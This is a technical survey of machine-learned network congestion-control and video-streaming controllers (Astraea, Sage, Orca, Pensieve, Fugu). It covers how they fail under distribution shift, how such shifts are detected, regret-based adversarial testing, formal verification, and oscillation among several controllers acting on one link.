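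Astraea's training covered round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds and links of 40 to 100 megabits per second. Within those ranges, two Astraea senders shared a link almost equally. Their shares became unequal when both had round trips of 160 to 200 milliseconds, and fairness also fell at capacities outside the training range. With four senders at 200 milliseconds, the rates settled quickly, but the sender that started first kept far more than its share. Astraea still used the available capacity well in these conditions, so an operator who monitored only total throughput would have missed the unfairness.

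Sage performed erratically when buffers were smaller than any in its training. Engineers compare a buffer with the bandwidth-delay product, the amount of data in transit when a link is exactly full. At 100 megabits per second and a delay of 80 milliseconds, this is 1 megabyte, or about 670 packets. The smallest buffers in the study held a fifth of that amount. With these buffers, Sage's sending rate was unstable and its results varied widely between identical runs. Against several Cubic senders, its throughput ranged from equal to the average Cubic sender's to 100 times as much. With larger buffers, a single Cubic sender eventually took nearly all the capacity from Sage.

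The learned controllers did badly when the path kept changing. Every 10 seconds, the researchers picked a new capacity between 1 and 100 megabits per second and a new round-trip time, measured on an empty network, between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Astraea reached less than half the best possible throughput, and Sage had the lowest throughput of the six controllers. Cubic did best, with BBR slightly behind.

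Astraea and Orca estimate congestion partly by comparing the current round trip with the shortest one so far. If the shortest was 20 milliseconds and traffic moves to a route that takes 120 milliseconds with no queue, the sender treats the extra 100 milliseconds as congestion and slows down, which cannot shorten the route. Neither policy was trained on paths whose delay when empty changed. Vivace was also slow, because it tries one rate per round trip and so its search takes longer as the delay grows. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) reports that after capacity dropped suddenly from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage needed 9.15 seconds to regain half its earlier limit on unacknowledged packets, while BBR needed 50 milliseconds.

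The learned controllers coped better with random loss. In a second test, the delay stayed at 100 milliseconds while capacity changed and the link randomly lost up to 5 percent of packets. Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than in the first test, and Vivace did better than all three. Cubic's throughput fell sharply because it treats every loss as congestion. BBR's rate collapsed too, because average loss exceeded the 2 percent its rule tolerates.

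Sage and Astraea also kept queues shorter than Cubic and BBR did. Astraea was the fairest of the six when two senders had different delays, a situation Cubic is known to handle poorly. When buffers were large, BBR was unfair even between senders with equal delays, because the second sender ended its start-up phase too early and never reached its fair share.

Hand-written rules also fail under some conditions, but an engineer can look up BBR's 2 percent limit before using it. From Astraea's training range, an engineer can tell that something may go wrong beyond 140 milliseconds, but not that fairness will fail while throughput holds up.

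Mazilu and colleagues used emulated links and could not obtain the code of some newer controllers, including one designed to stay fair over a wider range. Their results are therefore better evidence about the models they tested than about learned congestion control in general. They also suspect that Astraea's original fairness results looked exceptional because the test links had been set up to enforce equal shares.

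### The Puffer trial

Tests in an emulator don't show how an algorithm will perform for real users. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) described an early test with real users on Puffer, a public video-streaming website. They randomly assigned each viewing session to one of five algorithms without telling the viewer which. Each algorithm repeatedly chose how much to compress the next two seconds of live television. The picture may freeze if the video is compressed too little, and it looks poor if the video is compressed too much.

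The main comparison covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing time. With Pensieve, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, the picture was frozen 0.17 percent of the time. With a simple hand-written rule based on how much video the viewer's device had stored, it was frozen 0.19 percent of the time, but picture quality was better. Yan and colleagues concluded that the more sophisticated algorithms had not beaten the simple one, despite their good results in emulation.

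Their algorithm, Fugu, did better on both measures, with 0.13 percent and the best picture quality of the five. Fugu's neural network only predicts how long the next piece of video will take to arrive, and a conventional planning algorithm makes the choice. The researchers trained the network on Puffer's traffic, and they trained a copy of Fugu in an emulator using recordings of American broadband connections. With real viewers, the copy did far worse than the original and every other algorithm. Both versions had the same design, so the training environment must have made the difference.

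Retraining Pensieve on more realistic recordings from Puffer improved it somewhat but left the overall ranking much the same. A recording of capacity leaves out competing traffic and changes in delay, and the connection might have behaved differently if the algorithm had sent larger pieces of video.

The researchers retrained Fugu every day in case the internet changed, but they found no benefit over versions up to 11 months old. Later results were similar. Dietmüller and colleagues report that, over almost 900 days, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17 percent and cut frozen time by 4.17 percent compared with a version that had never been retrained. The difference in frozen time varied greatly from month to month.

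They suspected the choice of training data was the cause. Fugu trained on random samples, most of which came from ordinary sessions it already handled well. Their system, Memento, keeps unusual samples and discards some that have many close neighbours. It retrains only when the stored samples include enough cases that the previous training data didn't cover. In 292 days on Puffer, it retrained seven times, four of them in the first eight days. Video froze for 14 percent less time than with the version that was never retrained, and picture quality was 0.14 percent lower.

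Puffer therefore gives little support for constant retraining, at least for its own viewers. It gives stronger support for training on data from the real network and keeping the rare cases. The evidence is limited because frozen pictures are so rare that, even with a year of viewing per algorithm, a 20 percent improvement in frozen time could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues also acknowledged that a user from an unfamiliar network might still send Fugu "into a tailspin" before they could retrain it.

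### How a controller narrows its own data

Memento can keep a rare sample only if the system has collected one. A controller that does its job well may stop collecting them.

Suppose a switch has room for 60 packets in its queue, and a learned controller measures the queue every 10 milliseconds and trains on its latest 10,000 measurements. Under the rule it replaced, the queue often filled up and the switch dropped packets, so the data show that sending too fast causes loss. The new controller learns this and keeps the queue below 10 packets. After 100 seconds, all 10,000 measurements come from short queues and none includes a loss, so a model trained on them can't learn that loss is possible. If 80 packets then arrive in a burst, the switch drops 20 of them, and the earlier examples that could have taught the model how sharply to slow down are gone.

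In this example, the network does not change until the burst arrives. The controller's success removed the data it needs for an emergency. The fallback in OnRL had a similar effect because it took over before the policy encountered serious congestion.

*Fundamental limitations of online supervised learning in dynamic control loops* (Pintye, Kovács and Lovas, 2025) tested this effect in a simulated cloud service. The controller can add or remove up to 10 virtual machines at each step, and a small neural network predicts which choice will keep resource use closest to its target. The network learns from each result once and stores no old data. In some runs, every third decision was random for the first 1,500 steps.

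A run counted as a failure if its total error ended above a threshold that separated stable runs from runaway ones. The random decisions reduced failures from 21 to 8 in 100 runs with the smaller network, and from 26 to 13 with the larger one. The benefit faded after the random decisions stopped, which fits the explanation that the controller then resumed narrowing its data.

An operator could hardly make every third decision at random on a live network. The models also had only 42 and 101 parameters, and the simulated workload grew more variable over time, which made narrow experience especially harmful. Storing old data, as Memento does, would be a less disruptive remedy for situations the system has met before, but it would still need experiments, on the live network or in a simulator, to learn about new ones.

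### Errors that appear when the loop closes

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) classifies what can go wrong when a neural network trained on a dataset is then used in a control loop.

The identification error arises while engineers collect data, because an existing controller is usually running and reacts to the same disturbances that affect the measurements. In congestion-control logs, for example, low sending rates often coincide with long delays because the existing controller slowed down when other traffic filled the queue. A model could wrongly learn that sending slowly causes delay. This problem affects any controller that learns from logs.

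The action error arises when the frozen network takes over. Its parameters are never exactly right, so its actions move the system to slightly different states, where the parameters may fit less well. In one dimension, Lippi's formula for the lasting displacement is *b* / (1 − *φ*), where *b* is the displacement added at each step and *φ* is the fraction of any displacement that remains at the next step. If a small error adds one packet to a queue at each step, and the loop removes a tenth of the excess, *φ* is 0.9 and the queue settles 10 packets too high. Near the best operating point, the performance loss grows with the square of the displacement, so it is four times as large for an excess of 20 packets as for one of 10.

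The tracking error appears once the network learns online. The best parameters depend on the state of the system, which keeps changing, so the learner falls behind if it learns too slowly and overshoots if it learns too fast. Lippi shows that the step size *γ* must stay below 2/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) can curve. In the simplest case, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *γL*. With *L* = 4, a step size of 0.1 leaves 60 percent of the error, while 0.6 makes the error 40 percent larger and reverses its sign. Computing *L* for a neural network in a live loop is impractical, so Lippi caps the size of each update instead.

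He tested this on a simulated oscillator, a simple model of an exoskeleton joint that stiffens as it bends. A conventional controller stayed active throughout, and the neural network added a correction. The network was trained on 150 measurements of small movements, where the extra stiffness hardly shows, and then had to follow large ones. With the network frozen, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

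For the 36 stable runs, the mean squared tracking error was 0.204 with the conventional controller alone and 0.122 with the frozen network added. Online learning with capped updates reduced it to 0.0044, but the benefit depended on how fast the parameters could change. The error was 0.71 when learning was too slow and 19.3 when it was fast and without the cap, both much worse than without online learning.

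Lippi attributes the 64 failures to the action error, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The task changed from small to large movements when the neural network took over, so much of the shift came from the new task. The oscillator is also unstable by itself, whereas a buffer limits the length of a network queue. A classical adaptive controller without a neural network had an error of only 0.0062, so the case for neural online learning is weaker than the comparison with a frozen neural network suggests. The result about learning speed is more likely to carry over to network control because it follows from general properties of feedback.

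### Detecting shift in time

The quickest check is whether a measurement lies within the training range. Astraea trained on round trips of up to 140 milliseconds, so a single reading of 160 is enough for an alarm. This check would not have helped Sage, because a sender cannot measure the size of a buffer until it overflows.

Smaller shifts show up only across many measurements. Engineers can detect them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, across all possible values, between the fraction of training data below a value and the fraction of live data below it. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, found that a distance of only 0.02 could raise travel times by about 50 percent at a road junction with learned traffic signals. That figure won't transfer to data networks, but it shows that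 a small shift can matter. By the usual statistical rule, it takes about 4,600 independent measurements to distinguish a gap of 0.02 from chance. Successive network measurements resemble each other, so more would be needed in practice.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that runs as an xApp and keeps a running total of excess error:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *δ*/2)

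*S*ₜ is a measure of the model's error in the latest time window, *μ*₀ is its normal value, and *δ*/2 is an allowance for noise. The detector raises an alarm when the total *G* passes a threshold *h*. Suppose the normal value is 1, the allowance is 0.25 and a shift raises the error to 2. Each window then adds 0.75 to *G*, which passes a threshold of 5 after seven windows, or 0.7 seconds if a window lasts 100 milliseconds.

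But a low threshold also causes more false alarms. The average time between them is at least *e*^(*ωh*) windows, where *ω* depends on the noise. If *ω* is 1, a threshold of 5 guarantees an average of only 15 seconds between false alarms. A threshold of 15 guarantees almost four days, but raises the detection delay to about 2 seconds. That is a good trade-off for an operator, though 2 seconds is a long time for a fast controller.

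The table compares these delays, using the example figures above.

| Check | Data needed | Delay | Decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip outside the training range | One measurement | 160 ms | 1, at one per round trip |
| Running total of error, threshold 15 | About 20 windows | 2 seconds | 2,000, at one per millisecond |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.02 | At least 4,600 measurements | 4.6 seconds, at one per millisecond | 4,600 |
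| 20 percent change in Puffer's frozen time | More than a year of viewing | More than 6 days, if all viewers used one algorithm | Over 15 million |

Waiting until service gets worse for users is the slowest way to detect a shift. Engineers can instead watch for signs that the policy is uncertain, but some signs work better than others. In an early test on video streaming, *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) got promising results from detecting unfamiliar inputs and from measuring uncertainty about future reward. Uncertainty about the choice of action was a much poorer signal. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) nevertheless relies on this kind of uncertainty, measured for each policy in a group, and retrains the policies towards their combined choice. This could work when a shift causes errors in only some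 of the policies, but if they all favour the same wrong action with high confidence, retraining would reinforce the mistake.

Detectors also miss some kinds of shift. The xApp detector takes its baseline from the live system, so it would treat a mismatch with the simulator as normal if the mismatch was there from the start. A controller that narrows its own data sets off no alarm for unfamiliar inputs, because all its inputs are familiar. When a policy keeps learning, its behaviour also changes the measurements, and engineers have to decide whether to update the detector's baseline. If they do, the detector may miss a slow decline.

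*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) points out that even a correct alarm does not show what the controller should do instead. A large distance from the training data does not determine the direction or size of the correction. Retraining can provide a correction, but retraining Fugu took about six hours. Until retraining finishes, the operator can leave the policy running or switch to a fallback, which must also work under the new conditions. On a path with random loss, for example, switching from Astraea to Cubic could worsen performance.

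## Average performance, worst-case performance and hand-written rules compared

An operator choosing between a learned controller and a hand-written rule such as Cubic will usually want the more robust one. Researchers use "robust" in at least four ways, and a controller can be robust in one sense but not another.

The loosest sense of robustness is good average performance across many networks, but rare failures barely change an average. A controller that reaches 95 percent of possible throughput on 999 links and 5 percent on one other link has an average of 94.9 percent, well above that of a controller that reaches 90 percent on all 1,000.

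Robustness can also mean that a disturbance, such as measurement noise, reduces performance only slightly. Engineers then compare a controller's performance with and without the disturbance, so a controller that is mediocre in both cases may score very well.

A worst-case bound is a much stronger claim than one about average performance, because it covers every condition in a stated range. An example is that throughput never falls below half of what is achievable as long as packet loss stays under 1 percent. Ordinary tests cannot establish such a bound, because they may all miss a condition that violates it.

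Stability concerns whether a controller brings the network back to normal after a disturbance. Suppose a burst leaves a queue 10 packets too long. After ten control cycles, the excess falls to about 1 packet if each cycle removes a fifth of it, but grows to about 62 if each cycle adds a fifth. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, recorded Orca failing to recover. Orca uses a neural policy to correct Cubic's limit on unacknowledged packets. On an artificial link with a short queue and no noise added to the measurements, Cubic suggested a limit above 100 packets, but the policy kept cutting it to below 50, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time.

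### Regret

A terrible test result may be the network's fault. Regret separates the two causes by comparing the controller with the best alternative under the same conditions:

*R*(*e*) = *J*(best policy; *e*) − *J*(controller; *e*)

Here *e* is a sequence of network conditions, such as the capacity and loss rate in each successive interval, and *J* is a policy's expected total reward under them. Vivace's guarantee also concerned regret, but it measured regret against a single fixed rate. This definition measures it against the best policy in a chosen set, and that policy may change its rate any number of times.

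Suppose a link's capacity falls to 2 megabits per second, and the controller delivers 1.8 while the best alternative delivers 1.9. The regret is 0.1. A second link can carry 100 megabits per second but occasionally loses a packet to interference. The controller wrongly treats these losses as congestion and delivers 6, while another algorithm delivers 95, so the regret is 89. A search for the lowest throughput would pick the first link, where replacing the controller would achieve almost nothing.

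### Searching for avoidable failures

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* describes REGUARD, a system that searches for the conditions with the highest regret. The operator first limits the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss or how fast capacity can change. In each interval, a separate reinforcement-learning policy then observes the controller's performance and chooses the network's next capacity, loss rate or delay.

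The best possible policy is unknown, so REGUARD runs a portfolio of existing algorithms under identical conditions and uses whichever does best as the baseline. For Sage, the neural congestion controller trained on recordings of older algorithms, the portfolio is BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older loss-based rule. Each runs on its own copy of the emulated link so that its packets can't fill another algorithm's queue. The search policy's reward is the gap between the best algorithm's performance and Sage's, so it learns to create conditions that Sage handles badly but another algorithm handles well.

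The portfolio can only fall short of the true best policy, so a measured gap never overstates the regret, apart from measurement noise. Any failure that the search finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. REGUARD's theorem also limits how much worse the true worst case can be:

worst regret ≤ measured regret + *ε* + *δ*

The term *ε* is how far the search fell short of the largest gap it could have measured. The term *δ* is how far the portfolio falls short of the best policy under the true worst conditions. If the measured regret is 0.40, *ε* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.10, the worst regret is at most 0.55. The theorem also makes the harmless assumptions that rewards are finite and that a worst case exists within the operator's limits. But nobody knows *ε* for a search by reinforcement learning, which can get stuck. An operator can trust a failure that REGUARD finds but can't conclude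 that the controller is safe if it finds none.

REGUARD found conditions that caused large failures in all three controllers tested. Under those conditions, Sage lost an average of 63.8 percent of the achievable performance, compared with 1.7 percent on ordinary traffic. Park, a policy that assigns incoming jobs to servers, lost 43.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent. The paper reports losses of 43 to 64 percent across the three, although its detailed results for Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, are on a logarithmic scale. Randomly chosen conditions were enough to reveal a serious failure in Sage, which lost 40.7 percent under them.

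In one case, a fast link lost packets intermittently. Sage cut its sending rate sharply after the losses and achieved 94 percent less throughput than BBR, which used nearly all of the link's capacity.

Park performed badly on one sequence in which short bursts of large jobs preceded a stream of small ones. It sent 97 percent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers were idle. A simple rule that picks the server expected to finish soonest sent 81 percent of the small jobs to fast servers.

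Some of the measured regret would have been hard to avoid in practice. Pensieve's regret is measured against an oracle that knows the future bandwidth, which no real controller does. The largest mismatch came on a link carrying 0.001 megabits per second, where Pensieve chose video at 4.3 megabits per second and the oracle chose 0.3. Four seconds of video would take 20 minutes to arrive at the lower quality and almost five hours at the higher, so the regret is very large even though any viewer would have left in either case.

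The result also depends on the reward. For Sage, the reward gives throughput a weight of 0.60 and short delay a weight of 0.25. A sender that fills the link and builds an extremely long queue scores about 0.60, while one that uses half the link with no queue scores 0.55. An operator carrying video calls might well prefer the second sender. The reward does not include fairness to other traffic. Ware et al. (2026) built a separate tool, HarmGen, that searches for conditions in which one congestion controller does the most harm to others.

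REGUARD searched for failures only in learned controllers, and it compared each one with whichever of several alternatives performed best in hindsight. Cubic would also have high regret on a link with random losses, and so would BBR where losses exceed the 2 percent its rule tolerates. The results show that these learned controllers have large, avoidable failures, but they do not show that any single hand-written rule has smaller ones.

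### Rules that correct risky actions

REGUARD also uses the failures it finds to write corrections. It compares what the controller did in each risky state with what the successful algorithm did, and labels the state "push harder", "back off" or "abstain". It then learns short rules that predict the label from measurements the controller already has. The rules' thresholds come from ordinary traffic.

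One rule for Sage applies when packet loss has just risen to the top 5 percent of its usual range, round-trip time is in its lowest quarter, and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. A short round trip suggests that there is no queue, so the rule raises Sage's chosen rate by a fixed, limited step. When no rule matches, Sage's action goes through unchanged.

An engineer can read such a rule and challenge it. For example, a slow link with a very small buffer can also lose packets with almost no rise in delay. The readings might then look the same as they do without congestion, and sending faster would cause more loss. The limit on each correction reduces the damage but does not remove this ambiguity.

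In tests on failure conditions that had not been used to learn the rules, the first set of rules closed 85 percent of the gap for Pensieve, 80 percent for Sage and 79 percent for Park. The researchers then searched for new failures in the protected controllers and learned the rules again. Sage's average gap under the worst conditions found fell from 63.8 to 15.3 percent, then to 3.8 percent, where it stayed. Performance on ordinary traffic improved slightly. The rules raised Sage's decision time from 41 to about 50 percent of its 10-millisecond interval.

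The protection was uneven against failures found by other methods. It closed more than 90 percent of the gap for Sage on two other sets of difficult conditions. On a set generated by a tool called Indago, it closed only 22 percent for Pensieve and 36 percent for Park. Repeating the search is also a fairly lenient test, because it uses the same reference algorithms as the search that produced the rules. If all of those algorithms handle a condition badly, the protected controller can fail there undetected.

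### Learned controllers under hostile conditions

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *CCLab*. They also trained a reinforcement-learning adversary, but used it to attack hand-written rules as well as learned controllers, and found that the learned controllers were more robust.

The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy, a variant of Orca whose training rewards provably good behaviour. The hand-written ones included BBR, Cubic, Vegas, Illinois and TCP LP. Vegas slows down when delay rises, Illinois uses both delay and loss, and TCP LP, which is for background transfers, gives way to other traffic early.

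Chen and colleagues first designed the adversary to lower the reward used to train Orca. The results were hard to compare because some controllers ended up with longer queues and others with lower throughput and shorter queues. A sender can always shorten its queue by sending less. They therefore changed the adversary's objective to reducing link utilisation, the share of capacity in use, with a penalty if the average queueing delay fell below its normal level.

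In one set of tests, the adversary distorted the minimum round-trip time readings that all four controllers use to judge congestion. The table gives average utilisation of the simulated links, in percent.

| Controller | Correct readings | Readings off by up to 5% | Readings off by up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| Orca | 81.4 | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Vegas | 70.9 | 70.8 | 60.3 |
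| BBR | 81.5 | 76.9 | 66.8 |

Errors of 50 percent are far larger than ordinary measurement noise, and the researchers present the test as a way to diagnose sensitivity, not as a realistic attack. Anyone able to distort a controller's measurements could in principle degrade its performance, and these figures suggest that using a hand-written rule would not prevent this.

Orca looks much less robust in earlier tests by Yang and colleagues, where adding random noise of up to 5 percent to its reading of queueing delay cut utilisation by as much as 18 percent. The tests in the table distorted a different measurement, and a controller can be much more sensitive to errors in one input than in another. The table also shows averages over 14 links, whereas Yang and colleagues reported the largest drop.

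In the other set of tests, the adversary changed the link's capacity instead of the readings, within a range of 1 to 96 megabits per second. A limit of 48 megabits per second on the average change per step was meant to keep the conditions plausible. But two values picked at random from 1 to 96 differ by only 32 on average, so the adversary could still change capacity very abruptly.

Chen and colleagues recorded one hostile sequence of capacities for each of the six controllers, ran all six on every sequence, and compared the results with utilisation on random sequences under the same limits. The last column below shows each controller's regret, calculated from their figures. Regret here is the largest gap between that controller and the best of the six on any one hostile sequence, ignoring differences in delay.

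| Controller | Utilisation on random sequences (%) | Lowest on a hostile sequence (%) | Drop (points) | Largest gap to the best of the six (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 75.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| TCP LP | 85.6 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

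Both learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, had smaller drops than all four hand-written rules. They made much larger changes to their limits on unacknowledged packets, and those changes followed the link's capacity more closely. Chen and colleagues had expected the learned controllers to adjust their sending more smoothly than the rules did. TCP LP did worst, partly because it is designed to cut back when other traffic needs the link, and it treated the growing queue as a sign of that.

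The learned controllers compare less favorably in the regret column. Illinois dropped by 6 points more than Orca, but its largest gap to the best alternative was about the same. Illinois had more room to drop because it started at almost 99 percent. On the sequence designed to make Orca perform badly, Orca used 85.5 percent of the capacity with a queueing delay of 62 milliseconds. Cubic did better on both measures, with 95.4 percent and 51 milliseconds.

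### How both results can be right

REGUARD and CCLab disagree partly because they use different measures. REGUARD measures regret against the best of several algorithms, while CCLab's headline figures measure each controller's decline from its own baseline. CCLab's own data lead to a different assessment of Illinois when regret is the measure.

The controllers also differ in whether they build on a hand-written rule. Orca and Canopy multiply the limit set by one such rule, Cubic, by a factor between one quarter and four, while Sage has no underlying rule. CCLab's capacity tests also left out BBR, which did much better than Sage on the lossy link.

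The difference in disturbances may matter most. CCLab changed only capacity and kept the link's own delay fixed at 10 milliseconds, while REGUARD could also vary loss and delay. Mazilu and colleagues found in tests on changing paths that Orca is weak when the link's delay changes, because it mistakes a longer route for congestion.

The smaller differences CCLab reports are also somewhat uncertain, because it gives Orca's normal utilisation on simulated links as 81 percent in one comparison and 94 percent in another. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the paper. But Orca and Canopy's advantage over Cubic under abrupt capacity changes is probably real, since both beat Cubic by 6 to 15 points on the sequences built against Vegas and on those built against Canopy.

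This evidence does not support a general ranking of learned and hand-written controllers. An operator whose links mainly change in capacity has some reason to prefer Orca to Cubic. Where routes change or interference causes losses, the choice depends on which learned controller is compared with which hand-written rule. Lu and colleagues consider hand-written methods for mobile networks effective in well-defined conditions but hard to maintain when conditions and goals keep changing.

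### Training on the hard cases

A controller can also be trained on the sequences that defeat it, which is called adversarial training. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training with a mixture of hostile and ordinary sequences. When one in five training sequences was hostile, utilisation on the hostile test sequence rose from 85.5 to 91.7 percent, and queueing delay fell slightly. On ordinary simulated links, utilisation rose by 1 percentage point, but queueing delay increased from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

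Other mixtures worked badly. When one training sequence in ten was hostile, Orca did worse than before on both random and hostile sequences. With eight in ten, it reached 90 percent on the hostile sequence but only 34 percent on random ones, down from 96. The researchers suggest that a little exposure made the policy too cautious. Still, it is odd that one in ten was so much worse than either none or one in five, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

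REGUARD reports less success with Sage. Further training on difficult conditions recovered only part of the lost throughput and, in the worst case, increased Sage's performance gap on ordinary traffic about fifteenfold. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, which correction rules avoid by leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

Retraining also creates a new policy, which may have new weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained Orca on the earlier hostile sequence but do not report training a new adversary against it. Its improvement on that sequence is evidence that one weakness became smaller, but a different sequence could now be its worst case.

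### What a proof can cover

A controller may still have undiscovered failures after searches and retraining. Formal verification tries to rule them out by proving mathematically that the controller behaves acceptably for every input in a range.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied formal verification to Aurora, an early neural congestion controller. One desired property was that Aurora never lowers its sending rate when there is no packet loss and delay is close to its minimum. To check this, engineers use a solver to search for a counterexample, an input that meets those conditions but makes the neural network choose a lower rate. Any counterexample gives them a concrete failure to study. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the conditions, including untested ones.

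This is feasible partly because neural networks for congestion control are small and their inputs have clear meanings, such as delay or loss. A property about traffic is much easier to write down than one about image pixels.

Verification becomes harder when the property involves several decisions, because each decision affects the next input. The first version of the verification tool whiRL checked every sequence up to a fixed number of steps. It could find failures within that limit but could not rule out later ones. Version 2.0 added *k*-induction, which looks for a bad sequence of *k* steps starting from any state. Suppose the solver proves that Aurora cannot go four decisions in a row without raising its rate while conditions stay excellent. Then Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every four such decisions, however long it runs. If the solver does find a bad sequence, the result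 may be inconclusive, because the real system might never reach the state where that sequence starts. Engineers then have to try a larger *k*, which takes more computation.

A verifier can also correctly prove the wrong property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which describes a later verification tool, found an erroneous result in the whiRL papers and traced it to an incorrectly encoded property. The whiRL researchers confirmed the mistake.

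*Canopy*, first published as *C3*, measures how close a policy is to satisfying a property and includes that measure in the training reward. Older tools reported only whether the policy satisfied the property, which is little help in training a better controller. One property is that the policy must not raise its limit on unacknowledged packets after consistently long queueing delays, or lower it after consistently short ones. Another is that an error of up to 5 percent in the delay readings must not change the limit by more than 1 percent.

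The method passes a whole range of inputs through the neural network at once and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. If that range lies entirely within the permitted one, the property is proved. The calculated range can be too wide, so a failed proof does not show that the controller misbehaves. For example, suppose two neurons both output *x*, and the next subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but if *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the method tracks the two neurons separately, it calculates a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input into five equal slices narrows this to between −0.2 and 0.2 in each slice.

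Yang and colleagues used five slices in training and 50 in testing. When they trained Orca for the delay property, they could prove that it behaved correctly after long delays in 50 to 66 percent of time steps, about two to four times as many as for ordinary Orca. When they trained it for the noise property, the figure was 44 to 70 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for ordinary Orca. Noise that cut ordinary Orca's utilisation by up to 18 percent cut the noise-trained version's by at most 2 percent.

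This is an improvement, but it leaves many steps without a proof. Each certificate covers a range of values only for delay, with other inputs, such as throughput and loss, held at the values measured at that moment. It does not prove before deployment that the controller will behave well in all conditions. On recorded mobile links with large buffers, the version trained for the delay property kept queues much shorter than Orca did but used 7.5 percent less bandwidth.

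Each of Canopy's properties concerns a single decision. A sender's throughput over a minute depends on thousands of decisions and on how the network responds to each. To prove anything about that throughput, engineers need a mathematical model of the network, and Canopy has none. For Sage, the model would have to include Linux's packet timing, the acknowledgements, the queue and the changing link over hundreds of round trips.

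Even with a model, uncertainty can accumulate. If the calculated range of possible queue lengths grows by half at each step, it is 58 times as wide after ten steps. The range then includes so many queue lengths that cannot occur that the proof fails even for a good controller. Engineers can simplify the model to keep the calculation manageable, but the proof then applies only to the simplified network.

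A proof also applies to only one set of parameters, so engineers would have to repeat it whenever a controller that learns in service updates its parameters. They might manage a quick single-decision check after each of OnRL's updates, but they are unlikely to manage a long proof about the whole control loop.

Simple hand-written rules can also have serious flaws, but their behaviour over long periods is easier to analyse, so engineers can find such flaws before deploying the rules. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) studied "contracts", the relations between congestion signals and sending rates on which congestion-control algorithms implicitly rely, and found that many contracts lead to starvation, in which some senders get almost none of the capacity.

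## Conflict and oscillation between controllers

Engineers usually test and verify one controller at a time, but a working network runs many, and several may act on the same link or cell. Controllers that work well alone can destabilise the network when they run together, even if they share a goal.

### How five sound controllers can fail

Consider a controller that has to keep the load on a link at a target. Let *x*(*t*) be the excess load at step *t*, in megabits per second. At each step the controller removes a fraction *g* of the excess it sees, but its measurement is one step old:

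*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t*−1)

Engineers call *g* the gain. The stable gains can be found with a trial solution, *x*(*t*) = *z*^*t*, in which the excess is multiplied by the same number *z* at every step. Substituting it gives *z*² − *z* + *g* = 0. For gains between 0 and 1/4, both values of *z* lie between 0 and 1, so the excess dies away. Above 1/4, they are a pair of complex numbers of size √*g*, and the load swings above and below its target, with the swings changing by a factor of √*g* per step. The swings shrink if *g* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the loop is stable only for gains between 0 and 1.

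A controller with a gain of 0.3 is well inside that range. If five such controllers act on the same link, each removes 0.3 of the same excess, so their combined gain is 1.5. The table shows what happens after a sudden excess of 10 megabits per second at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
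| Five controllers | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 | 10 | −44.4 |

This failure depends on the delay. With up-to-date measurements, five controllers would turn an excess of 10 into −5, then 2.5, and soon settle. With a delay of one step, the system is stable with three controllers but unstable with four. With a delay of two steps, the limit on the combined gain falls to about 0.62, and the system is unstable even with three.

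Unlike the load in the example, a real load can't fall below zero or exceed the link's capacity, so the swings would grow to those limits and then continue. Real controllers also act at different moments, on noisy measurements, and traffic doesn't respond in exact proportion. The most important difference is that each controller in the example tries to correct the whole error, while a TCP sender halves only its own rate. Five senders that halve together therefore cut the total by half, as a single sender would.

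### Oscillating routes on the ARPANET

The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, had this problem long before machine learning. From May 1979, each node averaged the delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and reported any significant change to all the other nodes. Every node picked the routes with the lowest total delay. Khanna and Zinky (1989) explain in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* that this worked well in light traffic but not in heavy traffic.

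In their example, two equal links, A and B, join the two halves of the network, and most traffic happens to use A. Queues build up on A, its reported delay rises, and all the nodes move their traffic to B at the same time. The next reports show a long delay on B and almost none on A, so the nodes move their traffic back. Half of the capacity between the two halves is idle at any moment, and the swings last until traffic falls.

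In control terms, the gain was too high. A busy line's reported delay could be 20 times that of an idle line of the same speed. When an average link was 75 percent full, its reported delay was high enough to drive away more than 90 percent of its traffic.

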